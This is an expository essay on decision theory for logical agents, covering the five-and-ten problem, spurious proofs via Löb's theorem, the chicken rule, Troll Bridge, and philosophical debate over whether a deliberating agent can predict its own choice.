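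Benson-Tilsen marks the steps that go from "a proof exists" to "the agent finds it". These steps work only if PA can prove facts about the order of the search. Without those facts, the argument would show only that 0 is a provable payoff for the ten, which doesn't determine the agent's choice because 10 is provable too. Benson-Tilsen therefore calls this kind of self-knowledge dangerous. Demski and Garrabrant's program needs less of it, because it takes the five if it finds any proof that the five has the higher payoff, whatever else it finds.

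A theorem in the paper determines which action such an agent takes. For each action, the agent records either the true payoff or the first payoff on its list. If PA proves a wrong payoff for an action as well as the right one, it can infer that the agent won't take that action. Every payoff then becomes provable, and the agent records the first one it tries. Only the true payoffs and the first payoffs on the lists can therefore affect the choice. If ties go to the ten, the theorem gives these results for the five-and-ten problem:

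| First payoff tried for the five | First payoff tried for the ten | Bill the agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | five |
| 10 | 0 | five |
| 0 | 0 | ten |
| 5 | 10 | ten |
| 10 | 10 | ten |

The agent takes the five only if the first entry in its list for the ten is lower than both 5 and the first entry in its list for the five. Otherwise, it can take the ten even if it knows its search order perfectly, so the danger depends on the order itself.

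If a designer doesn't know the payoffs in advance, the only safe choice is to start every list with the highest possible payoff. Benson-Tilsen compares this to the chicken rule, under which an agent immediately takes any action it proves it will not take. In a comment on abramdemski and Garrabrant's post, Demski recommends another safeguard. A proof-based agent should look for the proof with the highest payoff instead of acting on any proof that ranks the actions. A spurious proof that an action is bad doesn't harm such an agent, because the same reasoning would also prove that the action is wonderful.

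### Limits on the length of proofs

The ordinary version of Löb's theorem requires a premise that covers proofs of every length, but a real search has to stop. If the agent considers only proofs of up to k characters, steps 1 to 7 show only that a proof of P within that limit would make P true, because the agent would never find a longer one. The theorem therefore does not apply, and an agent with a limit seems to avoid the problem.

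Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, closes this gap. Write P(k) for the sentence P about an agent whose limit is k, and □ₖ for "has a proof of at most k characters". In the case that matters here, the theorem states that if PA proves

□ₖP(k) → P(k) for every k,

then there is some threshold above which PA proves P(k) for every k. Steps 1 to 7 make no use of the size of the limit, so one general argument covers every k and PA can prove the premise. For every limit above the threshold, P(k) is then provable. And since P(k) is true only if the agent takes the five, the agent takes the five.

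The theorem requires a proof system that writes numbers compactly, for example in binary, and allows abbreviations. In the traditional notation of PA, which writes 5 as the fifth successor of 0, writing down the limit would take more characters than the limit allows. The theorem also covers limits given by other functions f(k), provided that f(k) grows fast enough. How fast depends on how the length of a proof compares with the length of PA's proof that it exists. Critch expects the two lengths to be roughly proportional in practical systems, in which case any limit that grows faster than the logarithm of k is enough, and k itself easily meets that condition.

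The remaining condition is that k exceed the threshold, but the theorem doesn't give the threshold's size. Below it, the search may find no proof, in which case Demski and Garrabrant's agent takes the ten by default. So the objection is right about agents with short searches. But these agents avoid the worse option because they fail to find a proof, so giving them more time to search could make them choose worse.

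A limit k on proof length does rule out any proof that traces the agent's whole run, as in Slepnev's construction. But the proof from Löb's theorem doesn't trace the run. It is based on what the program would do if a proof existed, and that argument is the same for every k. Applying it to a particular agent adds little more to the proof's length than the digits of k, about twenty binary digits for a limit of a million characters.

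Intuition is a poor guide to what bounded proof searches do. Critch considers FairBot, a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates if it finds a proof, within k characters, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two copies playing each other cooperate when k is large, although it seems that each would wait for the other until both searches ran out and both defected. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the copies would do, and all of them either guessed wrong or gave an invalid argument for the right answer. The copies do better than mutual defection because of the same kind of self-fulfilling proof that costs one agent five dollars.

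Critch (2019), in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb’s Theorem*, presents the result as applying to theorem provers and formal verification software. The blog post *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4* concludes that "infinite computational resources are not to blame for the weirdness". It also tentatively suggests that formal logic is not to blame either, and that other kinds of reasoning could produce the same behaviour.

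### Doubt about the hardware

An agent that reasons with probabilities need not be certain about its own action. Even if it knows its program perfectly, it can allow that the hardware might fail to run the program correctly. This doubt solves one problem, division by zero. The probability of an outcome given an action is the probability that both occur, divided by the probability of the action. If the agent is certain that it won't take the ten, the calculation for the ten is 0/0, which has no value, but any doubt makes the divisor positive.

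Demski and Garrabrant reply that the resulting number can still be unreasonable, because an agent that is 95 per cent sure it is in a five-and-ten problem can have the usual trouble within that 95 per cent. Suppose it has a spurious proof in that case that the ten pays 0, and values both bills correctly in the other 5 per cent. It then rates the ten at 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.50 dollars and the five at 5 dollars, so it takes the five, which keeps the spurious conditional true. With these figures, the agent would prefer the ten only if its doubt exceeded 50 per cent.

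In another of their cases, the agent rejects the right-hand path without needing a spurious proof. It is confident that it almost always goes left. A cosmic ray could damage its circuits and send it right, but it would then be insane, and many other bad things would follow. The agent therefore expects going right to turn out badly, and goes left. This belief may be accurate, because on the rare occasions when the agent goes right, it really is damaged. But the belief is about malfunctions, so the agent can't use it to judge where the right-hand path leads. Demski and Garrabrant say the agent has gone wrong if this is its only reason for always going left.

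A commenter on abramdemski and Garrabrant's post proposed a more careful use of doubt, in which the agent chooses a probability p of taking the ten and looks for a proof of how its expected payoff depends on p. The probability can be tiny but never exactly 0 or 1. A spurious proof would have to show that the payoff is 5 − 5p, which falls from 5 for taking the five to 0 for taking the ten. The agent would then choose some tiny probability ε and expect slightly less than 5. But the ten pays 10, so the agent would get 5 + 5ε, slightly more than 5. Acting on the proof would make its conclusion false, so the argument from Löb's theorem would break down.

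Garrabrant answered that this agent sometimes takes the ten, which makes the proposal a form of forced exploration rather than mere doubt. He also described a case where the problem arises outside the agent. Suppose the agent has a twin with the same code, and both get nothing if they take different bills. The agent can prove that the two will act alike, which gives a payoff of 5 + 5p. But it doubts only its own action, not its twin's identical one. If it can also prove by Löb's theorem that the twin takes the five, then taking the ten would break the match, and the payoff is 5 − 5p. Garrabrant assumed that an agent with two conflicting results falls back on the five. Both twins then take the five, so nothing contradicts the spurious proof.

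The commenter replied that the twin runs the same code and so has the same small chance of doing otherwise, which blocks both proofs. This reply works only if the agent applies its doubt to every place in the world where its decision occurs. Garrabrant's complaint was that the proposal implicitly assumed a boundary between the agent and its environment, which an embedded agent does not start with.

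## Does it help if the agent cannot prove what it will do?

If a formal system can prove that an agent will not take some action, it can also prove that the action leads to any payoff at all. Spurious proofs rely on this. The chicken rule blocks them by making the agent immediately take any action it proves it will not take.

Suppose an agent with this rule faces the five-dollar and ten-dollar bills, and PA proves that it will take the five. PA then also proves that it will not take the ten, so the agent takes the ten. The earlier argument from Löb's theorem needed a proof that would make its own conclusion true, but this proof would make its conclusion false. If PA is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, no such proof exists, and the agent never has to carry out the instruction.

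Nesov came up with the chicken rule in 2011, and Slepnev built an agent around it in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011), where UDT stands for updateless decision theory. Nesov's first wording, recalled in a comment on that post, was "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Vladimir_Nesov, 2012) relates the rule to a standard proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever halt. If such a predictor existed, a program could run it on itself and then do the opposite of what it predicted. An agent with the chicken rule treats its own formal system as the predictor. A sound system proves no false predictions, so it fails to prove what the agent will do.

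### The agent with an oracle

Slepnev's agent of 2011 can ask an oracle whether any given sentence has a proof in a formal system S, such as PA. It has three steps:

1. If S proves that the agent does not take some action, take that action.
2. Otherwise, find for each action a payoff that S proves would follow from it. If some action has no such payoff, give up.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff found in step 2.

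Slepnev's earlier agent needed a limit on the length of proofs, to exclude proofs that retraced the agent's own run. Slepnev came to see that limit as a "magic constant", because nothing in the description of the world determines how large it should be. Without a limit, the agent might find a misleading conditional first and act on it. An agent with the oracle and the chicken rule needs no limit.

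One reader doubted that an oracle could answer questions about a world containing a program that consults the oracle. Slepnev replied that the agent uses the oracle only to check whether a search for a certain proof would ever end. For the argument to work, S seems to need only the fact that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question.

Two lemmas show that the agent solves Newcomb's problem, with action 1 again meaning one box and action 2 meaning both.

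The first lemma is that S proves that action 1 yields $1,000,000 and that action 2 yields $1,000. Both proofs use only the code of the world, as they did for Slepnev's earlier agent.

The second is that S proves no other payoff for either action. Suppose S also proved that action 1 yields $42. An action cannot yield two different payoffs, so S would prove that the agent does not take action 1. Step 1 would then make the agent take an action that S had proved it would not take. S would have proved something false, which a sound system never does.

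The agent therefore compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and takes one box.

Slepnev first wrote that a violation of the second lemma would make S inconsistent, and readers pointed out that it would only make S unsound. A consistent system can still prove falsehoods, as PA does when "PA is inconsistent" is added as an axiom. Slepnev's original claim holds for the first action that the agent checks in step 1. If S proves that the agent does not take this action, the agent takes it, and S can verify that too, so S proves a contradiction. The agent reaches the second action only if the first check finds nothing, and to verify that, S would have to prove that it lacks a certain proof. Since an inconsistent system proves everything, S would then be proving its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

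For the same reason, S cannot prove the second lemma. The agent gets the right answer without being able to prove that its comparison is free of misleading payoffs. Set theory proves that PA is sound, so a set theorist can prove that a PA-based agent takes one box. This proof does not trigger the chicken rule, which responds only to proofs in the agent's own system. A reader had suspected a paradox, because any system that proves the agent takes one box also proves that it does not take both, and the rule should then make it take both. Someone who proves what the agent will do must use a different system, and in this construction the difference between the outside standpoint and the agent's own is partly a difference in logical strength.

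### What "optimal" means for this agent

Slepnev also wanted to define what it means for an action to be best in a deterministic world. Comparing true material conditionals doesn't help, because every such conditional about a rejected action is true.

Slepnev defines the best action relative to the agent's formal system, S. If S proves a payoff for every action, the optimal action is the one with the highest proved payoff, and the agent always takes it. The definition works because a sound S proves at most one payoff for each action. The world is still deterministic, but the oracle puts that determinism "just out of the formal system's reach".

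This kind of optimality depends on how much S can prove. If S cannot prove what some action leads to, the agent gives up at step 2. Slepnev expected this to happen in many games against a program that differs from the agent. A reader suggested counting an unproved payoff as 0. Slepnev agreed that such an agent would work, but was uncomfortable calling its choices optimal.

Real programs have no oracle, so Nesov describes a finite version. Suppose each action's real payoff has a proof of length at most L. If a misleading payoff for the same action also had a proof that short, the two could be combined into a proof, only a few steps longer than 2L, that the agent does not take the action. The agent therefore first searches up to that greater length for proofs that it does not take some action, and if it finds one, it takes that action. After that it can safely search for proofs about payoffs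 up to length L.

The programmer has to know L in advance. One reader pointed out that the protected length is also part of the agent's code, and changing the code might change L. Nesov agreed that this was possible. It does not happen in Newcomb's problem, because the honest proofs do not use the agent's code.

### Hiding the agent from its own logic

Nesov at first thought that the chicken rule had solved a larger problem. If S cannot prove that the agent does not take an action, adding "the agent takes this action" to S as an axiom produces no contradiction. S therefore provides a consistent theory of what would follow from each action, even though the agent takes only one of them.

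In a later comment on Slepnev's post, Nesov found the construction less interesting, because one can get much the same result by replacing the agent in the world with another program that always behaves identically but whose behavior S cannot determine. S then cannot rule out any action. But the replacement has to be made everywhere the agent's decision occurs, including in programs with different code that return the same answer. Finding all those places requires already knowing how the world depends on the agent, which is the problem the construction was meant to solve.

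Nesov considered whether the agent could avoid this by making itself incomprehensible to S, so that nobody would need to operate on the world from outside. An agent with the chicken rule does this. If S can prove that another program always agrees with the agent, S cannot rule out any action for that program either, so nobody has to locate the agent's copies. Nesov wondered whether this was a "formalization of free will by an act of then-mysterious free will".

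The doubt seems right when a theorist wants to know what some other program could have done. Soares and Fallenstein's program that always returns Low has no chicken rule, so PA can prove that it does not return Med, and the misleading conditionals remain. But the doubt does not affect the two lemmas for an agent that runs the rule itself.

Benson-Tilsen has a different complaint, that the agent seems to be "deliberately sabotaging its own self-knowledge". It is also unclear whether an agent able to edit its own code would keep the rule. Viewed from outside, the rule is harmless, because a sound system never triggers it. But the agent would find the rule hard to endorse, because it cannot prove that its system is sound. It therefore cannot prove that the rule will never make it take a terrible action merely because it had proved that it wouldn't.

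The chicken rule also fails the test of reasons, because "I have proved that I will not do this" is no reason to do it. But the rule does stop a prediction from taking the place of a reason, if crudely. A reader of Slepnev's post proposed an agent without the rule. This agent ignores any action that S proves it will not take and picks the best of the rest. One reply called this fatalist. If S proves that such an agent takes action 1, it takes action 1, whatever the action leads to. It asks "What do the laws of nature say I'm going to do?" when it should be asking what to do.

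The rule only prevents the agent from proving what it will decide. The agent can still prove what each decision would lead to. Nesov suggests that an agent may control an event when it cannot predict the event outright but can predict it given an assumption about its own choice. Some philosophers also hold that people cannot predict a choice while they are making it, though their arguments do not depend on Gödel's theorem.

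### Doing without an explicit rule

Slepnev later found a version without a separate instruction to play chicken. It uses provability logic, which is used to study what arithmetical theories can express about their own provability (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Sentences in this logic combine the ordinary connectives, such as "and", "not" and "if", with the symbol □.

*Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (Slepnev, 2014) starts with an agent that consists of a single sentence A. Its "action" is to be true or false, and it wants another sentence, O, to be true. A satisfies the equation

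A ↔ □(A → O),

where ↔ means "is true exactly when". In words, A is true exactly when PA proves that A's truth would imply O. The result depends on how O is related to A:

| O | A | O's truth value |
|---|---|---|
| the same as A | true | true |
| the negation of A | false | true |
| 0 = 1 | false | false |

In the first row, PA trivially proves A → A, so A is true. In the second, if A were true, PA would prove that A implies its own negation, and hence that A is false. So if PA is sound, A is false. O is true whenever A has any influence over it. Slepnev calls this influence logical causality, since no sentence of arithmetic physically causes another.

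The full agent has several actions and ranks the possible outcomes. It collects every provable conditional from an action to an outcome, picks one with the best outcome, and takes that action. It needs no explicit chicken rule because, as with the safeguard that Demski recommends, a proof that the agent will not take an action would only make that action look as good as possible. The 2011 agent needed the explicit rule because it used only one payoff per action, so a misleading low payoff could have hidden the true one.

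The new agent can sometimes prove what it will do. Suppose the only outcomes are getting 5 and getting 10, and the agent takes the ten-dollar bill in a tie. PA proves that if the agent takes the ten, it gets 10. Since no outcome is better, PA also proves that the agent takes the ten and therefore does not take the five. From this, PA proves the misleading conditional that if the agent takes the five, it gets 10. The two bills tie, so the agent takes the ten. When a reader of Slepnev's post pointed out that such conditionals survive, another commenter concluded that "we don't need to eliminate all spurious counterfactuals, only the malignant ones".

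Unlike an agent following the explicit rule, the agent in this example knows what it will choose, and it still chooses well. It is safe because a proof that it will not take an action can never make that action look worse.

Agents like this have a strong guarantee on problems where PA can prove that the outcome depends only on which action the agent takes. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* compares such an agent with any rival procedure that can be written in provability logic. Suppose the agent's system includes enough true axioms to prove which action the rival takes and what outcome the rival gets. The agent looks for a proof that some action leads to the best outcome, then the second best, and so on. It either stops at a better outcome than the rival's or reaches the rival's outcome and finds a proof that the rival's action leads there, so it does at least as well as the rival.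 According to a comment on the proof, the axioms don't need to be tailored to each problem, because a strong enough assumption of consistency is sufficient. The guarantee also holds with an explicit chicken rule.

It doesn't cover problems where the outcome also depends on why the agent acted.

### Troll Bridge

In *Troll Bridge* (Demski, 2019), an agent wants to cross a bridge with a troll underneath. If the agent crosses for a stupid reason, such as faulty logic, the troll blows up the bridge with the agent on it. The agent can also stay where it is. For an agent that reasons in PA, the payoffs are:

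```
def universe():
    if agent() == "cross":
        if PA is inconsistent: return -10
        otherwise: return 10
    otherwise: return 0
```

The agent takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove, and stays if it can prove nothing useful. This kind of agent avoids the trap in the five-and-ten problem. PA is consistent, so a program that always crossed would get 10, but the proof-based agent proves that crossing gives a payoff of −10.

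Let B be the sentence "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10".

| Step | Claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | PA proves B. | First supposition |
| 2 | The agent crosses. | Second supposition |
| 3 | PA proves that crossing pays 10, or that it pays 0. | PA proves that staying pays 0, so the agent crosses only on a proof that crossing pays at least as much. |
| 4 | PA proves that the agent does not cross. | By steps 1 and 3, PA proves two different payoffs for crossing. |
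| 5 | PA proves that the agent crosses. | By step 4, PA proves that crossing pays 10, and it can verify that such a proof makes the agent cross. |
| 6 | PA is inconsistent. | Steps 4 and 5 |
| 7 | The payoff is −10. | The code of universe() |

Steps 2 to 7 use the supposition in step 1, that PA proves B, to derive B, the statement that if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves that if B is provable, then B is true. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves B. The agent finds that proof, compares −10 with 0, and stays.

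Step 5 is an implicit form of the chicken rule. If PA proved that the agent would not cross, it would also prove that crossing yields 10, and the agent would cross.

Demski's proof goes straight from step 3 to step 6, and readers filled in the gap. It also supposes that the agent crosses and then applies Löb's theorem inside that supposition. A reader objected that this is not valid in general, because the theorem requires a proof of □B → B, and a supposition that implies □B → B is not enough. The order of suppositions used here avoids this problem.

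Demski objects to the agent's reasoning rather than to the mere fact that it stays. The bridge is safe only if PA is consistent, and an agent that relies on proofs in PA cannot establish that, so one would expect it to be unsure what would happen if it crossed. Instead it is certain of disaster, and it reasons as though it could make arithmetic inconsistent by crossing.

Staying is even the optimal action by Slepnev's definition. If PA is sound, it proves exactly one payoff for each action, −10 for crossing and 0 for staying. The chicken rule guarantees that the theory of what follows from crossing is consistent, but not that it describes what would happen if the agent crossed.

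### Reasoning from the action back to its cause

Demski credits the results to Sam Eisenstat, whose original example has no troll. In *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, Eisenstat gives the agent a choice between action 2, which always yields 5, and action 1, which yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not. The agent takes action 1 only if PA proves that action 1 yields 10. By an argument like the one above, PA proves that action 1 yields 0, so the agent takes action 2 and gets only 5. Eisenstat was testing a proposal for using proof lengths to identify the conditionals that matter, but the diagnosis applies beyond that proposal.

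The central step is to suppose that the agent takes action 1 and infer that its search for a proof must have succeeded. Eisenstat calls this inference "causally backwards", because the search causes the action. The inference is logically valid, and it would be a good way to explain an action that had already happened. But when people ask what would follow from an action, they normally hold its causes fixed and consider only its effects. Causal models do this by cutting the links between an event and its causes before supposing that the event occurs. Eisenstat points out that nobody yet had a good equivalent for logical facts.

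Demski compares Troll Bridge with the smoking lesion, a standard problem for evidential decision theory. In that problem, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. An evidential reasoner refuses to smoke because smoking would be a sign of the lesion, even though refusing does not remove it. In Troll Bridge, logical inconsistency takes the place of the lesion, since it would make the agent cross and the troll destroy the bridge. According to Demski, both kinds of agent add an action to what they already know and see what the world then looks like, so they treat their own actions like observations.

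A reader objected that the example depends too much on the agent's code. If the agent crossed by default whenever its search found nothing useful, step 3 would fail, because crossing would no longer imply that PA had proved anything. Demski answered that the troll could also blow up the bridge when the agent crosses by default, which would be another stupid reason for crossing. The agent then no longer reasons as if it controlled arithmetic, but it still rejects crossing because crossing would show that something had gone wrong with it.

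Demski is criticising how the agent reaches its conclusion, so it is legitimate to change the troll to suit the agent, as long as the troll punishes only what the procedure's own supporters would call a mistake. If Troll Bridge were only a contest for points, the change would be open to a strong objection, since a world that inspects an agent's code can punish any procedure. The procedure's supporters do not all agree on what counts as a mistake, and Demski reports that some defenders of proof-based agents consider it perfectly sensible for the agent to think that its action controls whether PA is consistent.

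### A loss of 0.000001

An agent that requires proof has no way to take a calculated risk, so Demski also gives a version for an agent that uses probabilities. The agent assigns probability 1 to whatever it can prove and 0 to whatever it can disprove. Its rule is:

1. If the probability of crossing is 0, cross.
2. If the probability of staying is 0, stay.
3. Otherwise, take the action with the higher expected payoff, and stay if there is a tie.

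The first two instructions are a chicken rule for probabilities. The agent needs them to avoid dividing by 0. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the first instruction.

Suppose the agent can prove that crossing yields −10, and suppose that it crosses. The proof makes the expected payoff of crossing −10, which is worse than the 0 it gets by staying, so the agent did not cross for the expected payoff. It must have crossed because the probability of crossing was 0, and in that case the troll blows up the bridge. So if there is a proof that crossing yields −10, then crossing does yield −10. By Löb's theorem there is such a proof, so the agent stays.

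The figure of −10 matters to the argument only because it makes crossing look worse than staying, so any loss would do. Demski points out that the agent would still refuse to cross if the explosion meant a loss of only 0.000001.

Suppose someone standing at the bridge gives a 1 per cent chance to the explosion. With so small a loss, crossing is worth

0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 0.000001 ≈ 9.90.

Staying would be better only if the chance of an explosion were above about 99.99999 per cent. The agent evaluates crossing by supposing that it crosses, and on that supposition it is certain that its logic has failed. So even if it thinks a fault in its logic is very unlikely, it never weighs that small risk against the benefit of crossing.

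One reader thought that a more realistic agent, unsure about mathematics as well as about the world, would estimate a 99 per cent chance of success and cross. Demski replied that such an agent still accepts proofs, so once it finds the argument from Löb's theorem, it becomes certain of the conclusion and drops its earlier estimate. The agent only has to accept the proofs it sees and eventually see this one; it doesn't need to know every logical truth. Demski describes a similar problem for some agents that learn from experience, which can cross safely many times before they find the proof and stop.

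### The dilemma about the chicken rule

All of Demski's examples depend on some version of the chicken rule, which leads to what Demski calls a "fascinating catch-22". Without the rule, an agent can reject a good action because it has proved that it won't take it. With the rule, the agent can prove that taking a certain action would mean its logic had broken down, and reject the action for that reason.

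Demski considers giving up the rule but finds the drawbacks very serious. Spurious proofs are a much more common danger than trolls, so the agent would need some other protection against them, perhaps a full account of what would follow from actions it does not take. Eisenstat's example already counts against one such account, the proposal about the lengths of proofs. Another possibility is that Troll Bridge is too hard, and that any agent that reasons logically about itself will be vulnerable to a similar problem.

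Both problems come from the same kind of conditional. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent uses the fact that it doesn't take the ten to prove what would happen if it did. In the bridge problem, it uses what would have made it cross to prove what would happen if it crossed. Neither proof is based on the ten-dollar bill or the bridge itself. The chicken rule blocks the first kind of proof by preventing the agent from proving that it won't take an action. But the agent must still suppose some explanation for taking that action, and the one it derives is that its logic is inconsistent.

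### Is it sane to conclude that crossing would be insane?

The first commenter on Demski's post defended the agent by putting its argument in a form that sounds like ordinary prudence. Suppose I cross, the commenter reasoned. Then I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, which means I have proved that I am consistent. Only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency, so the bridge will blow up, and I had better not cross.

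Demski agreed that the reasoning was not obviously pathological, but argued that it goes in the wrong order, and gave an example from chess. A player can force checkmate in four moves by moving the queen into danger. The player believes that only poor players move their queens into danger, and that a poor player would bungle the rest of the sequence. The player therefore expects to bungle it after moving the queen, and chooses another move. This is a mistake, because the player should judge whether the move is foolish by working out what it leads to. A player who assumes from the start that only a fool would make the move can end up avoiding it solely because it looks foolish, which it does only because the player avoids it.

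The commenter answered that such caution is often reasonable. A player with evidence but no proof that a sacrifice wins may sensibly give weight to how often similar sacrifices fail, which is usually. A player whose skill varies from day to day, and who has just made several bad moves, should be wary of a plan that only someone in good form could carry out.

Demski conceded much of this, agreeing that it can make sense to expect more bad moves after a move that looks bad, and that the reasoning at the bridge would make sense too if it were really of that kind. But Demski still rejected circular reasoning in which a move looks bad only because bad moves would follow it, and bad moves would follow it only because it is a bad move.

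The proof-based agent may escape this charge. It acts only on proof, and Gödel's theorem gives it an independent reason to think that nothing could prove the bridge safe. If it ever found itself crossing, it would have good grounds to suspect its logic. Demski allowed that this agent might be more like the sensible chess player than the foolish one.

This defence doesn't work for the probabilistic agent, which has no policy against taking risks and, before it finds the proof, no reason to think that crossing would be foolish. With a possible loss of 0.000001 and a possible gain of 10, it has an excellent reason to cross. Its certainty of disaster depends entirely on an argument that would fail if the agent didn't accept it. The objection to the chicken rule therefore still applies to agents that can weigh risks, even if the commenter's defence works for agents that demand proof.

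Another reader said that a person at the bridge might think "I'm generally pretty reasonable, so I think I'll do fine", cross, and refuse to consider the matter further. Demski replied that this requires a way of knowing when to stop thinking, which is also an unsolved problem. The dangerous proof is short, so the agent would have to stop early, but an agent's early conclusions are often its least reliable. If it stops because it has seen where the proof leads, it has already found the proof.

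Another commenter traced the mistake to the agent's point of view. An onlooker who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should conclude that its logic is inconsistent and expect an explosion, because the step is evidence about what caused it. The commenter held that the agent should consider only what its action would cause while it is deciding, and Demski agreed that this was the problem. The proof correctly describes what an observer should infer from seeing the agent cross, but the agent has not yet decided whether to cross.

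## Can someone who is deciding also predict the decision?

The agent at the troll's bridge has not yet decided whether to cross. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether someone who is still deciding can have any expectation of what she will do.

*Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) describes a friend who has come into some money and says he will probably gamble it away at the track. He agrees that it would be better to save it or repair his house, but says he is only predicting what he will do, and that anyone who knows him would predict the same. Though his evidence may be excellent, something still seems wrong with his attitude, because he speculates about his own conduct as if it were not up to him.

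Levi (2007) argues in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* that nobody can decide what to do and predict it at the same time. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, separates a weak thesis from a strong one. The weak thesis is that a person who is choosing is never certain that she will or won't take a particular option. The strong thesis is that she doesn't assign her options any probabilities at all, so a diner choosing between red and white wine could not even think herself 60 per cent likely to order the red. Both theses concern only the choice she is making now. Levi and Spohn both allow her to estimate what she will order next week.

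### Betting on one's own act

The arguments for the strong thesis began with bets. Many theorists measure how strongly a person believes a claim by the price at which she would either buy or sell a bet on it. If she would take either side of a bet that costs $90 and pays $200 if the claim is true, her betting rate is 90/200, so her probability is 0.45.

Spohn argued in 1977 that betting rates fail to measure people's probabilities for their own acts. In Rabinowicz's reconstruction, an agent prefers act B to act A but would switch to A for a gain of more than $4. A bet on A that costs $10 and pays $15 would bring her $5, so she should buy it and do A. A bet that costs $4 and pays $6 would bring her $2, so she should refuse it. The price is two-thirds of the payout in both cases, but her choice depends on the size of the gain, so she has no betting rate for A. If probabilities are betting rates,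 she has no probability for A either.

Levi reaches the same conclusion by supposing that she does have a betting rate. Take the choice between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill, and let the agent also buy, for 99 cents, a bet that pays $1 if it takes the ten. It now has four options:

| | Buy the bet | Refuse the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Take the ten | $10.01 | $10.00 |
| Take the five | $4.01 | $5.00 |

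At any price below $1, the best option is to take the ten and buy the bet. At exactly $1, an agent that takes the ten breaks even on the bet. The betting rate for taking the ten is therefore 1. If this is also the agent's probability, the agent is certain that it will take the ten. By the weak thesis, the five is then no longer an option. But principles of rational choice are supposed to reject some of the options, and here only one remains. Levi concludes that the agent should not assign such probabilities.

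Rabinowicz objects that this argument shows only that the agent would buy the bet together with taking the ten, not that it would buy the bet on its own. A driver behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but if he doubts that he will change lanes, he should not accelerate. Levi replies that an agent that controls both the bet and the act cannot have such doubts while it still treats the act as something to decide.

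Levi and Rabinowicz agree that the price an agent would pay, while deciding, for a bet on its own action does not reveal how strongly it believes that it will act. Rabinowicz takes this as a reason to stop identifying probabilities with betting rates. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, draws the same lesson from a case that involves no deliberation. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if a million dollars depended on it, he would probably lie awake worrying. The bet would change his chances of sleeping, so it is a poor way to measure them.

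Rabinowicz also designs a bet that would not have this effect. The agent agrees to buy or sell a bet on its own act, whichever the other party demands, with no idea which it will be. Suppose the agent gives the act a probability of 0.45 and the bet pays $200. At a price of $90, buying and selling both break even on average. At $80, selling would lose $10 on average, so an agent that guards against the worst case refuses. The acceptable price therefore reveals the probability without giving the agent a new motive to act. Rabinowicz admits that people are rarely so uncertain about what the other party will demand, but the example shows that a probability can exist even when ordinary bets can't measure it.

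### Would the prediction be any use?

Levi calls an agent's probabilities for its own options "a useless epiphenomenon as far as deliberation is concerned", though he does not say that an agent who has them would contradict itself. Spohn agrees. Once an agent has compared its options and found the best one, it can easily predict that it will take that option. But the prediction follows from the decision and adds nothing to it, so a model of the decision can leave the prediction out.

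Rabinowicz answers that a belief can be useless without being harmful. If someone had good evidence yesterday about what she would choose today, starting to deliberate doesn't undermine it. Her prediction may even help her avoid spending time on an unattractive option that she is very unlikely to take. Spohn replied privately that decision theory is not a theory of how deliberation proceeds.

The philosopher James M. Joyce also rejects the strong thesis, but he gives these probabilities a limited role. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, quote him as saying that the probabilities help explain how an agent's beliefs cause its actions but cannot justify those actions. Joyce considers it always fallacious to reason "I am likely (unlikely) to A, so I should A". The agent that takes five dollars because it has proved that it will do so makes a similar mistake.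 Joyce's rule permits an agent to predict its action but not to use the prediction as a reason for it, so the rule supports the test of reasons, under which a step in a decision procedure has to count in favour of an action.

Hájek has a more direct answer to Levi's worry that nothing would be left to reject. An agent may be certain that it will choose rationally without yet knowing which option is rational. Until it works that out, it can still regard the other options as possible. If it saw the answer immediately, it would not need to deliberate, and the slogan should be that "rationality crowds out deliberation".

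This reply fits a proof-based agent well. Slepnev's agent returns the action with the highest payoff it can prove, but it can't tell from that rule which action it will return until it has completed the search. Levi's argument starts with an agent that already prefers the ten, so it applies to the end of deliberation and not while the agent is still finding out what it prefers.

### Dividing by zero

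An agent that is certain of its own choice faces the division by zero that doubt about the hardware avoids. In symbols, the usual definition of the probability of an outcome B given an act A is

P(B|A) = P(A and B) / P(A), provided that P(A) is greater than 0.

Suppose the agent assigns probability 0.01 to taking the ten-dollar bill and is sure that it would get $10 if it did. The probability that it takes the bill and gets $10 is then also 0.01, so the probability of getting $10 given that it takes the bill is 0.01/0.01 = 1. If the agent becomes certain that it won't take the bill, the calculation becomes 0/0, which is undefined, and an evidential decision theorist who defines conditional probability as this ratio can no longer assign a value to taking the bill.

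Rewriting the definition to avoid division does not help. When P(A) is 0, the equation P(A and B) = P(B|A) × P(A) becomes 0 = P(B|A) × 0, which holds for any value of P(B|A). The agent could assign a probability of 100 per cent or zero to getting $10 if it takes the ten, and still satisfy the equation. Material conditionals have the same weakness, because an agent that knows it won't take the ten can accept any statement about what follows from taking it.

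Levi's weak thesis does not fully solve the problem, because Levi distinguishes a probability of 0 from certainty that something will not happen. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the probability that the share of heads never settles at one half is 0, but that outcome is still logically possible. An option might likewise have a probability of 0 and remain a serious possibility. The strong thesis seems to make the problem worse, since it leaves P(A) with no value to divide by.

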